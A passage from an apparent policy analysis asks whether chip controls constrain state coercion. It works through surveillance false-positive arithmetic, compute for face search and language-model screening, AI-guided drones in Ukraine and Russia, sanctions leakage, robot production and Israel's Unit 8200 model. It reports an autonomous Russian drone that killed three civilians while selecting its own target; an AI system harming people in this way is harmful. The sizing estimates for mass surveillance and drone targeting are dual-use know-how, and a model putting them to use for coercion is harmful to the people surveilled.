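Searching for faces takes slightly more computing. Suppose a system turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and compares it with the lists for 100 million people. Each comparison takes about 1,000 operations, so one search takes about 10^11, and producing the new face's list might add 10^10. One accelerator could search for about 3,600 faces a second. A metro with 10 million trips a day, each passing ten cameras, would need about a third of one chip's daily capacity. Rush hours, video decoding and finding the faces in each frame would raise the requirement, perhaps to a few dozen chips. The stored lists would fit in the memory of two H100s.

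Moscow's metro system and Iran's street cameras are of this kind, so a chip embargo would probably have to be almost total to stop them. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's cameras were failing to stop women from defying the dress code even before the January 2026 uprising. A camera can identify a woman without a headscarf in a fraction of a second, but the state still has to fine her, summon her or send someone to arrest her, and do the same for everyone else who has stopped complying.

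A government can pass part of the cost of surveillance to private platforms, as China does. Since March 2022 it has required large platforms whose recommendation systems can affect public opinion to register details of their algorithms. Other rules require generative AI services to carry out identity checks and have people review politically sensitive functions. When a platform checks posts on its own servers with its own moderators, it supplies computing and labour that the police budget doesn't have to cover.

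### Why rare threats produce floods of false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian illustrate their argument about mass screening with a system that scans one million people, ten of whom are threats. The system is 99% accurate, which here means that it flags 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 10 | 9.9 |
| Everyone else | 999,990 | 10,000 |

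The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

In a list of about 10,000 flagged people, 999 of every 1,000 are not real threats. Checking everyone on the list would take about 5,000 staff hours at 30 minutes per person. A 99.9% accurate system would still wrongly flag 1,000 people, or 100 for every real threat.

The system's operators can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but they will then miss more real threats. In a hypothetical case, a higher threshold might cut false alarms from 10,000 to 100 but catch only five of the ten threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening surveillance before a sensitive date and abruptly loosening it when people object.

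Their main example of such a swing is the end of China's zero-covid policy. The health codes put some people in quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. Protests spread in November 2022, and Beijing dropped most of the restrictions on December 7. This case is a poor test of the argument about false alarms, because the economy was also under strain and people were angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been just as strict if every code had been correct.

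The share of flags that are false also depends heavily on how rare threats are. If 10,000 of the million people support an opposition movement, the same system flags 9,900 of them and about 9,900 others, so half of its flags are right. Police can get a similar improvement by searching a smaller group. Among 1,000 friends and colleagues of a known activist, ten of whom are organisers, the system would flag all or nearly all of the ten and about ten others. A state with good files on its opponents can narrow its searches this way and get far fewer false alarms than one that scans everybody.

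### Whether more computing can reduce the errors

Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic" is true of a single check with a fixed error rate. But a state can run a second check on the people it has flagged, and the result then depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

Suppose the second check is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the first check's. It wrongly confirms 1% of the 10,000 innocent people on the list, which leaves 100, and misses 1% of the real threats on it. If the two checks share some errors, the second cannot remove them.

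| Checks | Wrong flags | Threats still flagged | Staff hours to review the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| Two, with independent errors | 100 | 9.8 | 55 |
| Three, with independent errors | 1 | 9.7 | 5 |
| Two, with 30% of wrong flags shared | 3,070 | 9.8 | 1,540 |
| Two, with identical errors | 10,000 | 9.9 | 5,000 |

The extra computing is cheap. If the first check uses travel patterns and the second has a language model read a year of each flagged person's messages, at 10,000 tokens a day, the model would read 3.65 million tokens per person. Doing this for everyone on the list would cost about $3,700 and take roughly 500 chip-hours. In the best case, it would save nearly 5,000 hours of human work.

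Whether such a saving is possible depends on what the state is trying to find out. Two face-recognition models given the same blurred photograph will tend to confuse the same two people, so running more models on it will not help much. A second photograph or an identity card can settle the matter, because a person's identity can be checked. There is no record to check for whether someone will join a protest next spring. Messages and travel records may both make the same trade unionist, journalist and teenager look suspicious, in which case they are not independent checks.

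Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people under surveillance avoid detection by inventing new slang, leaving their phones at home and moving conversations offline, so a model trained on past dissidents gets worse at finding current ones. Local officials may also inflate or hide alerts to please their superiors. If each check catches only 60% of careful organisers, two independent checks in a row catch 36%. Adding checks then reduces false alarms but misses most of the people the state is looking for.

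Their claim is too strong for identification but much closer to the truth for prediction. I expect more computing power to help a secret police force find someone it already wants, but to help far less in predicting who will become an opponent.

### How many people the state still needs

A single scan requires 5,000 staff hours per million people, which three full-time officials could cover in a year at 1,700 working hours each. The workload becomes heavy when a state scans a large population repeatedly. The table shows how many full-time reviewers a country of 100 million would need if each scan produced new errors and each review took 30 minutes.

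| How often the state scans everyone | Reviewers after one check | Reviewers after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 300 | 3 |
| Once a month | 3,500 | 39 |
| Every day | 107,000 | 1,200 |

Daily scanning would probably need fewer reviewers than this, because the system would flag many of the same innocent people each day and reviewers could mark them as cleared. The state would then risk missing people who start organising after they have been cleared.

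Officials can also review badly. Sania and colleagues found that weak compliance by users can nullify human oversight. If reviewers spend one minute on each name rather than 30, the work takes 167 hours instead of 5,000, but they will catch few mistakes. The need for review limits a state only if it wants accurate results or fears the anger of people it wrongly punishes.

A ruler who doesn't care about mistakes can skip the review, but then has a much longer list of people to act against. Suppose two officers need four hours to find and detain each person. Detaining everyone on the first list would take about 80,000 staff hours per million residents, sixteen times as long as reviewing the names. Two independent checks would reduce the detention work to under 900 hours. Skipping review therefore takes far more police time than it saves in analyst time, unless software can carry out the punishment,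 such as by blocking a train ticket.

Following people takes even more labour. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping a pair of officers on duty around the clock takes more than eight people working 40-hour weeks. In a country of 100 million with 1,000 real threats, following all of them would take about 8,000 officers. Following the million people on an unchecked list would take more than eight million. Cameras can replace much of this work once the police know whom they want, because a face-recognition system can show where a suspect was last seen and officers only have to make the arrest. This is probably the largest saving in labour that existing AI offers a secret police force, and it requires very few chips.

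Informants are harder to replace. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance in China depends more on the party's organisation, police and informants than on advanced technology. An informant can report what people said in a room with no phones. Informants may lie or settle grudges, but these errors are largely unrelated to those that automated surveillance makes because of bad lighting or an unusual bus journey. An informant's report can therefore provide a more independent second check than another camera could.

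An informant network needs many people. A country of 100 million with one informant for every hundred residents would have a million informants, about nine times the number of reviewers it would need for daily scanning with a single check. Somebody has to recruit them, meet them and judge whether they are telling the truth. A language model running on a handful of accelerators could sort and compare their reports, but buying chips would not give a government informants in a factory or a mosque where it has none.

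## Chips and factories behind drones and robots

A state that has found the people it wants to coerce still has to threaten them or use force, which it could do with drones. Ukraine and Russia now do much of their fighting with them. Ukraine's drones flew nearly 357,000 missions in April 2026 and struck over 160,000 targets, according to the country's commander-in-chief, quoted in the Kyiv Post. Each drone has to carry its own computer, so an army that wants AI in its drones needs many small, cheap chips instead of a few thousand accelerators, and it also needs factories.

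### What an armed drone computes on board

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can break the link to the pilot with radio noise, and AI guidance is mainly a way to counter it. Russian jamming causes about 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones to crash before they reach their targets, according to New York Times reporting cited by DroneXL (2026).

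The onboard computer has up to three jobs. It recognises targets with a small neural network, which marks the objects in each video frame that resemble something in its training pictures, such as a truck. It follows a target by finding the same object in the next frame and correcting the drone's course. It navigates without satellite signals, which armies also jam, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, stresses that the computer matches images without understanding the situation as an operator would.

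Usually a pilot chooses the target and the software flies only the last stretch. The Times reports that this stretch is roughly 400 yards, and the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gives 500 metres for its own system. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would cover those distances in 13 to 18 seconds.

A small model is enough for this because it only has to tell apart a few kinds of object and doesn't generate text. If checking a frame takes 10 billion operations, as in the earlier example of number plates, checking 30 frames a second takes 300 billion operations a second. Blanco (2026), in *Drones autónomos Nvidia IA*, gives the top speed of Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a common edge module, as 100 trillion operations a second. The detector would need 0.3% of that, or 3% if it used the chip very inefficiently. A jammed drone could not use a better model in a distant data centre because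 it has lost the radio link it would need to reach it.

| | Jetson Orin module | H100 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Price | a few hundred dollars | about $30,000 |
| Power | 10 to 25 watts | up to 700 watts |
| Peak speed, 8-bit arithmetic | up to 100 trillion operations a second | about 4,000 trillion |
| Where it runs | inside a drone, robot or camera | in a data-centre server |

The accelerator is about 40 times as fast but costs 60 to 100 times as much, so the module provides more raw arithmetic per dollar. Modules can't replace accelerators for training large models, because they have too little memory and no fast links to one another. But drone makers have little need to train large models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets. They often start from publicly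 available models and train them further on classified battlefield footage, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). The footage is probably harder for an outsider to get than the computing power.

### Russian drones with Nvidia modules

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone then in use near Sumy, can search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The service found a Jetson Orin module inside the drone's minicomputer, which came from the Chinese company Leetop. Most of the other parts were also Chinese.

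This account comes only from Ukrainian intelligence, and part of it is inference. The service assumed that the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with terrain photographs, because it has only one satellite-navigation unit. A pilot can also fly the drone over a mobile-phone link. The parts therefore show that the V2U can carry out image recognition, but not how often it has picked a target on its own.

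The evidence from Zaporizhzhia a year later is stronger. On July 6, 2026, a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*) that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

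| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Two Molniya drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia held Jetson Orin modules | Times reporters photographed them; Nvidia identified the modules |
| The drone that killed the three people was of the same kind | Ukrainian investigators and officials |
| It flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals | Ukrainian officials |
| The modules held terrain images and a list of target types | Ukrainian officials and experts |

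Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The missing radio is weaker evidence of self-targeting than it seems, because a drone that used terrain images to reach a fixed point would not need one either. The list of target types in its software would distinguish a self-targeting drone, but no independent expert has reported examining that list. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to Kyiv, told the Times that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The module alone is weaker evidence than that, since the V2U carried the same one along with a link for a pilot. Self-targeting is still the most likely explanation given all the evidence.

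Russia has continued to build AI into its weapons. Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* reports that at least four types of Russian weapon contain the Nvidia module, including a version of the long-range Shahed drone and a new cruise missile. A Ukrainian air force officer said in October that the jet-powered Geran-4 can recognise and follow targets, but that it is hard to judge how much Russia uses AI, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. In December the analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and that they still made many errors in recognising targets. He expects Russia to put AI into more of its weapons in 2027, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

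Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were also testing self-targeting drones in Crimea. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests by late August.

### Why controls on the modules leak

Nvidia told the Times that the Orin is a consumer product with many useful applications, and that its buyers include students and start-ups. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely. The company has an interest in saying it cannot solve the problem, but in this case it is probably right.

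Controls on data-centre chips work as well as they do because those chips are expensive and large buyers stand out. Modules for 100,000 drones, at $400 each, would cost $40 million, about the price of 1,300 H100s. Robot makers, camera firms and universities buy the same modules, so a seller has no reason to suspect an order for a few hundred. A Chinese firm had also built the V2U's module into a finished minicomputer before it reached Russia, so to stop that sale, American officials would have had to police the Chinese firm's customers.

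The Cipher Brief reports that Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China together account for 86.2% of shipments of battlefield goods to Russia. To close this route, a government would need help from at least the largest of them, and China has little reason to help.

Even a perfect ban on the Orin might not ground many drones, because guidance over the last few hundred metres needs so little of its capacity. Cheaper computers already seem to do that job. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026) reports the company's claim that its system adds around 10% to the cost of a drone. For a $400 module to add only 10%, the drone would have to cost $4,000. TASS's *Auterion, Skyfall to deliver 50,000 AI-powered Shrike FPV drones to Ukraine* describes an order worth about $107 million, which suggests that each drone costs roughly half that with Auterion's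 AI guidance included.

Drones that navigate and choose targets on their own need more computing power than other drones, so a chip ban could affect them more. Russian engineers would have to rewrite and retest their software for another chip, which might take months. Russia is also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, as Bondar (2026) describes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

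Armies can use fibre-optic cable instead of AI guidance. Russia fitted many drones with a spool of optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved far more effective than AI. The length of the cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs a pilot, but the drones don't need advanced chips.

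### What sanctions still cost Russia

Leaky controls can still make an army pay more and wait longer. The best recent evidence comes from the KSE Institute in Kyiv. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows 50 types of goods that matter for Russian weapons, from chips to machine tools. The value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half after the 2022 controls and has not recovered, although its arms industry now needs more of them. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

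By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times as much for these goods as China's other customers did, a premium of about 300%. Compared with what the rest of the world pays all its suppliers, Russia's premium stayed below 50% for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently. Russia also paid China a premium in 2021, before the controls, and Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the later rise. Their data covers whole categories of goods, so it does not give a price for drone modules. The premium was smallest for chips and communications parts, which suggests that 300% is too high for an Orin.

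As with accelerators, a higher price hurts large buyers most. If Russia paid $1,600 for a module that normally costs $400, fitting 10,000 drones would cost an extra $12 million, a small sum for a country at war. But Russia also wants up to 500,000 FPV drones a month, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%*, a report by the news site Censor.NET. Fitting all of those would cost an extra $600 million a month, or $100 million if the premium were only 50%. Sanctions may therefore be better at keeping AI out of Russia's cheapest drones than out of its arsenal as a whole.

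Processors are probably being rerouted more than they are running short. Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, replaced the Western suppliers of processors and controllers, and Risinger and Hilgenstock think many of these chips may still be Western products.

Court records provide evidence of delay. *Sanctions hit harder than bombs* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes a Russian case in which a company failed to deliver a drone power supply because it could not make the connectors, and a court penalized it. Connectors are much simpler than processors, but the power supply could not be finished without them. Pressure on particular suppliers can also work. In Ukrinform's *New foreign components have again been found in Russian drones*, Ukraine's presidential adviser on sanctions, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says that Dutch parts have almost disappeared from new Russian drones, while chips from the Swiss-based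 company STMicroelectronics still turn up.

### How many Ukrainian drones use AI

Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and it plans to make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The defence minister said the armed forces obtained 3 million FPV drones in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). The Australian Army Research Centre gives 4.5 million FPV drones for the same year, but that is close to other estimates for drones of every type, so the Centre probably mistook a total for all drones for an FPV count.

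AI guidance has spread quickly from a small base. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January, but it did not say how many there were (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and the armed forces use over 70 types of AI system to strike targets, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026).

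The ministry also tested drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in three attempts. A drone can pass this test even if it often misses. One that hits 70% of the time would pass 78% of the time, so if all seven companies' drones were that accurate, five or six would be expected to pass.

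Major Maksym Gromov reported a similar rate from the front. His unit launched 608 AI-guided Lupynis drones in five months, and 436 of them, about 71%, hit the target, according to Resilience Media (2026). He gave the figures at an event co-organised by The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis, so they may come from a unit that did unusually well.

No official figure exists for the share of Ukrainian drones that carry AI guidance, and the available numbers give a very wide range. According to a single defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-made drone with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September, and most of those strikes used AI. With the 50,000 Shrikes and about 5,000 drones from a new German production line, the total is some 65,000, or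 just under 1% of the 7 million drones planned for 2026. The true share must be higher, since this total leaves out almost all of the 200 companies. It is probably below half, because Gromov said that it would transform the battlefield if "even half" of the drones Ukraine buys had such guidance.

Progress has been slower than the industry predicted. In 2025 The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, expected most frontline drones to have autonomy within six to nine months, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. A year later the ministry still said that guidance "needs to be scaled up".

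Soldiers complained about the price and quality of the early systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Ukraine’s AI Drones Aren’t a Breakthrough Yet* lists poor cameras, unreliable software and trouble with moving targets, hills and forests. One soldier said he would rather have three ordinary drones than one with AI, because advanced chips and extra cameras made the AI drone so expensive. Which is better value depends on the jamming. If an AI drone costs three times as much and hits 71% of the time, ordinary drones are better value wherever more than 24% of them hit. Where jamming brings down 90% of ordinary drones, the AI drone is much better value.

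Those complaints date from mid-2025, and the technology has improved since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range ones that attack Russian supply convoys in 2026. Money remains short. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. If The Fourth Law is right that its guidance multiplies success rates by two to four, 600 guided drones could make as many successful strikes as 1,200 to 2,400 ordinary ones. Chips add to the price of each drone, but none of these accounts describes a factory that stopped production because it could not get chips.

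Ukraine has become less dependent on Chinese parts. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on them in the first year of the war, compared with about 38% by 2025. But for ordinary components, China still has more power than the United States to slow Russian or Ukrainian production.

### How fast factories could build robots

In Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made 16 million drones, 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots) and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They also count 33 million wheeled robots, most of which are vacuum cleaners.

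Building a new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine if cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Drones depend less on special factories, and Ukrainian firms began by assembling them in workshops. Auterion and the Ukrainian company Airlogix announced a joint venture in Germany in February 2026 and won a contract in April, according to Evertiq's *Auterion Airlogix JV receives contract for AI-guided strike systems* (2026). By early September, the venture had begun production of more than 5,000 long-range drones, as Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026) reports. Seven months from announcement to production is very fast for Germany, but the companies used an airframe that Airlogix had already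 developed in the war.

Among the parts, precision gearboxes are the scarcest. They sit between a robot's motors and its joints and trade speed for strength. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, and a typical humanoid needs six of them, so current output is enough for

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

A second type of gearbox gives the same limit of 500,000 humanoids a year, since 2 million are made annually and each robot needs four. For quadrupeds the limit is about 750,000. These are upper bounds because they assume that no gearboxes go to other buyers. Production is still far below them. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would take about two and a half years to grow from 16,000 to 500,000. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to at least double by 2028.

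Denain and Rivière also looked at how much past wars sped up production. In the United States, fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the war multiplied the annual growth factor by 2.2. For Soviet tanks the multiplier was about 1.4. They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the normal range for an emergency. With that speed-up, production of quadruped robots would double every five to eight months.

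That range leaves out two of the six cases. American synthetic rubber was far above it, with an acceleration of 4.65 from a starting output of almost nothing. World production of FPV drones was below it, with an acceleration of about 1.2, because growth rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. The drone figure is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's output, which grew 2.75-fold in 2024 alone. Perhaps the world count includes many civilian drones, which the war did not affect. A country that commits its economy to one weapon can evidently increase production much faster than a world average suggests.

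### Which machines could add force within a year

The table projects each type of machine one year ahead from its 2025 output, at the growth rates that Denain and Rivière found.

| Machine | Made in 2025 | One year later | Main limit over that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 16 million | 21 million | Money, cameras and software |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 190,000 | Factories, and what the robots can do |
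| Humanoids | 16,000 | 64,000 | What the robots can do |

AI-guided drones could add to a state's coercive force within a year, and in Ukraine they already have. A militia could benefit too, since a thousand Orin modules would cost it about $400,000, or $1.6 million at four times the normal price. It would also need people to adapt the software and fly the drones. Denain and Rivière mention chips as a possible limit only once the world makes hundreds of millions of drones a year. The memory shortage could matter sooner, because edge modules use ordinary working memory, and manufacturers are making less of it so they can make more memory for accelerators. The shortage would raise the price of modules before it stopped anyone from buying them.

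Explosive drones can kill soldiers, burn trucks or frighten people off a road, and unarmed ones can follow a crowd, but drones cannot search a flat, arrest a striker or guard prisoners. A ruler who wants to empty a square without killing anyone still needs police, so the millions of drones on order will strengthen armies and insurgencies more than they strengthen ordinary police forces.

Ground robots can do a little of the remaining work. Ukraine fielded nearly 15,000 of them in 2025, triple the previous year's number, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Reports 3 Million FPV Drones Supplied to Its Armed Forces* (2025). They carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and patrol. In one month reported by the Ukrainian command, they completed about 2,000 missions, compared with 304,000 for aerial drones. A police force could buy a thousand basic quadrupeds for about $1.6 million and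 have them patrolling with cameras within a year, freeing some officers for other duties.

Humanoids will add almost nothing in that time. Most buyers today want them for research or marketing, because they can do little useful work. A government that bought all 64,000 would own machines that cannot reliably stack a warehouse shelf, let alone handcuff someone who resists. Accelerators may limit humanoids, because developers need them to train better software, but edge modules do not. A state without accelerators could wait for someone else to train that software and then buy the robots.

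## Specialist staff and the time it takes to get them

A government that buys drones, robots or accelerators also needs people to make them work. Researchers design and train leading models. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips, databases and networks running. Integrators adapt models trained by others to police or military tasks, such as transcribing phone calls in a local dialect. Operators and maintainers fly the drones, run the searches and repair the equipment.

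A couple of hundred researchers can evidently train a model close to the best, which is fewer than the cost of such a model might suggest. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University traced the careers of 201 people named on DeepSeek's main papers. Most people who do this work have an advanced degree or several years' experience in a laboratory, so a government that started with school-leavers would probably wait eight to ten years for trained researchers.

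Integrators are quicker to train, at least if they already know some of the subject. Ynetnews' *Meet the IDF's new AI researchers reshaping military intelligence and operations* describes a six-week Israeli army course whose second class had 20 graduates. Graduates go to units across the army to build tools that sort recorded audio, map terrain from images or summarise flight debriefings. Most arrive with a background in data science, and many have degrees, so the six weeks come on top of several years of education. If the school ran classes of that size back to back, it would produce about 160 integrators a year.

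Drone crews are needed in much larger numbers. Ukraine flew 357,000 drone missions in April 2026. If each crew flew five missions a day on 20 days of the month, that would have taken about 3,600 crews of four, or about 14,000 people.

| Specialists | Job assumed | People | Training for a school-leaver | Training for someone in a related job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | One model like DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 8–10 years | 1–2 years |
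| Infrastructure engineers | One cluster of 2,000 chips | 20–50 | 4–6 years | 3–6 months |
| Integrators | 20 police or army projects | 100–160 | 3–5 years | 6 weeks |
| Drone crews | 357,000 missions a month | 14,000 | 1–3 months | A few weeks |

These figures are guesses, except for the size of DeepSeek's team, the number of missions and the Israeli course. The guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the gap between the weeks it takes to train a drone pilot and the most of a decade it takes to train a researcher is much larger. A state that downloads its models can do without the researchers.

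### Three theories of what holds armies back

Political scientists disagree about why some militaries use new technology well and others don't. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a military needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change its recruiting, training and operations. The British navy had the first aircraft carrier, in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers on battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed.

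Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies this theory to AI. He thinks finished models can spread easily, especially if companies develop them for civilian customers, but how much an organisation must change to adopt them depends on the use. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyses drone video, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. Replacing a few crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the status of the pilots who run an air force. Horowitz expects armies to need new job categories and to promote people who understand both AI and military operations.

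Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on the civilian economy. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through armed forces and most helped those with a strong electrical industry to draw on. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it had too few electrical firms and skilled people to electrify its forces as thoroughly as Britain did. It kept pace with Britain in submarines, a much narrower technology. Ding told UBS that he judges a country's skills first by how many people can do "good-enough AI engineering tasks". In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommends training more of them through community colleges and certificates, and thinks the United States is better placed than China to build this workforce.

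Horowitz thinks commercially driven AI could spread quickly to many armies and narrow the gaps between them, while Ding and Dafoe expect it to preserve the lead of strong armies backed by strong technology industries.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, focus more on the people who use the systems. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a truck. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether hitting the truck is worth the risk to the people beside it. AI makes prediction easier, which raises demand for judgement because decisions need both.

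Armies will probably automate tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics and administration. People will probably keep control of command and strategy, where data is poor and goals are disputed. Giving a machine a clear goal but poor data is dangerous because it may identify the wrong target with high confidence and fire on it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) argues that the conditions that made AI profitable for companies may not exist in war.

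The Pentagon's own staff work fits this theory poorly. Much of it is administration, which Goldfarb and Lindsay consider a good candidate for automation, yet *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter 2026) found little sign of a revolution there in September. Horowitz's account of slow organisations fits better, although staff officers also spend time on disputes that data cannot settle.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has a different problem when applied to secret police work, because better judgement has no value to a ruler who accepts many wrongful arrests instead of seeking good decisions.

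### How Israel called up its language-model experts

Israel is the clearest example of a state getting scarce specialists quickly. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, the army set up a team to explore language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, later described the early hope of replacing all intelligence officers with AI agents.

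The team at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run the model on the unit's closed network. Other models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects in intercepted calls. The unit had the recordings but too few people who knew how to build a large language model.

Israel mobilised 360,000 reservists after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. *Militarised AI*, in the London Review of Books, notes that some held senior positions at Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Experts from technology companies began to enlist in Unit 8200, and the head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs confirmed that some of his employees worked on the unit's language model during reserve duty. One source told +972 Magazine that the unit trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly obtained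 through surveillance of Palestinians.

Mobilisation gave the unit, within weeks or months, people it would otherwise have needed years to train. The model took longer, and the unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, at least nine months after the call-up. +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

Computing power probably explains little of that delay. A hundred billion words is roughly 133 billion tokens. If the model had 70 billion parameters, one pass through the data would take 5.6×10^22 FLOP by the rule of six, and 64 accelerators could finish it in about 25 days. A model a tenth that size would take two and a half days. Nobody has published the model's real size, and the unit may have needed many attempts. Still, preparing the data and testing the results could easily have taken longer than the training.

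The war did create a shortage of computing for other work. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the fighting strained the army's servers and made it rely more on outside suppliers. By March 2024, the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times higher than just before the attack. The army could rent that capacity, but no commercial model that handled the dialects was available.

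The war also contributed to the progress by bringing money, urgency and more willingness to take risks. Most of what is known about the reservists' contribution comes from unnamed sources and the project's own leader. Few states could copy the method, which relied on Israel's reserve system and large technology industry. This fits Ding's theory well, because the army could call up experts only because civilian companies had already trained them at their own expense.

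Smaller models have also reduced the army's need for some specialists. Commanders in the West Bank can now read intercepted Arabic in Hebrew without waiting for Unit 8200's translators. They choose people to arrest from growing lists, and one source described a division commander who "wants 100 arrests per month". As Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect, more people now make decisions that once passed through trained linguists, but there is little sign that the decisions require better judgement.

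Israel has since reorganised its forces to keep such skills. In May 2026 it opened a unit called Alumot, which combines combat soldiers, technologists and AI experts, according to JNS's *IDF establishes AI unit to preserve information advantage on the battlefield*. In December the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a separate branch for unmanned systems and AI, alongside the air force, ground forces and navy. This could give specialists their own route to promotion, as Horowitz recommends. JNS's *IDF chief announces formation of new AI and space military branches* reports that Zamir also warned that AI is letting Israel's enemies close technological gaps that took decades to open. His warning is closer to Horowitz's prediction than to Ding's, though he had reason to stress the threat when announcing a new branch.

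### China keeps more of its researchers

Few countries produce as many AI graduates as China. Its education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities in 2019, and by 2024 more than 500 offered one. The quality of these courses varies, so the number of universities is a poor measure of how many graduates could train a leading model.

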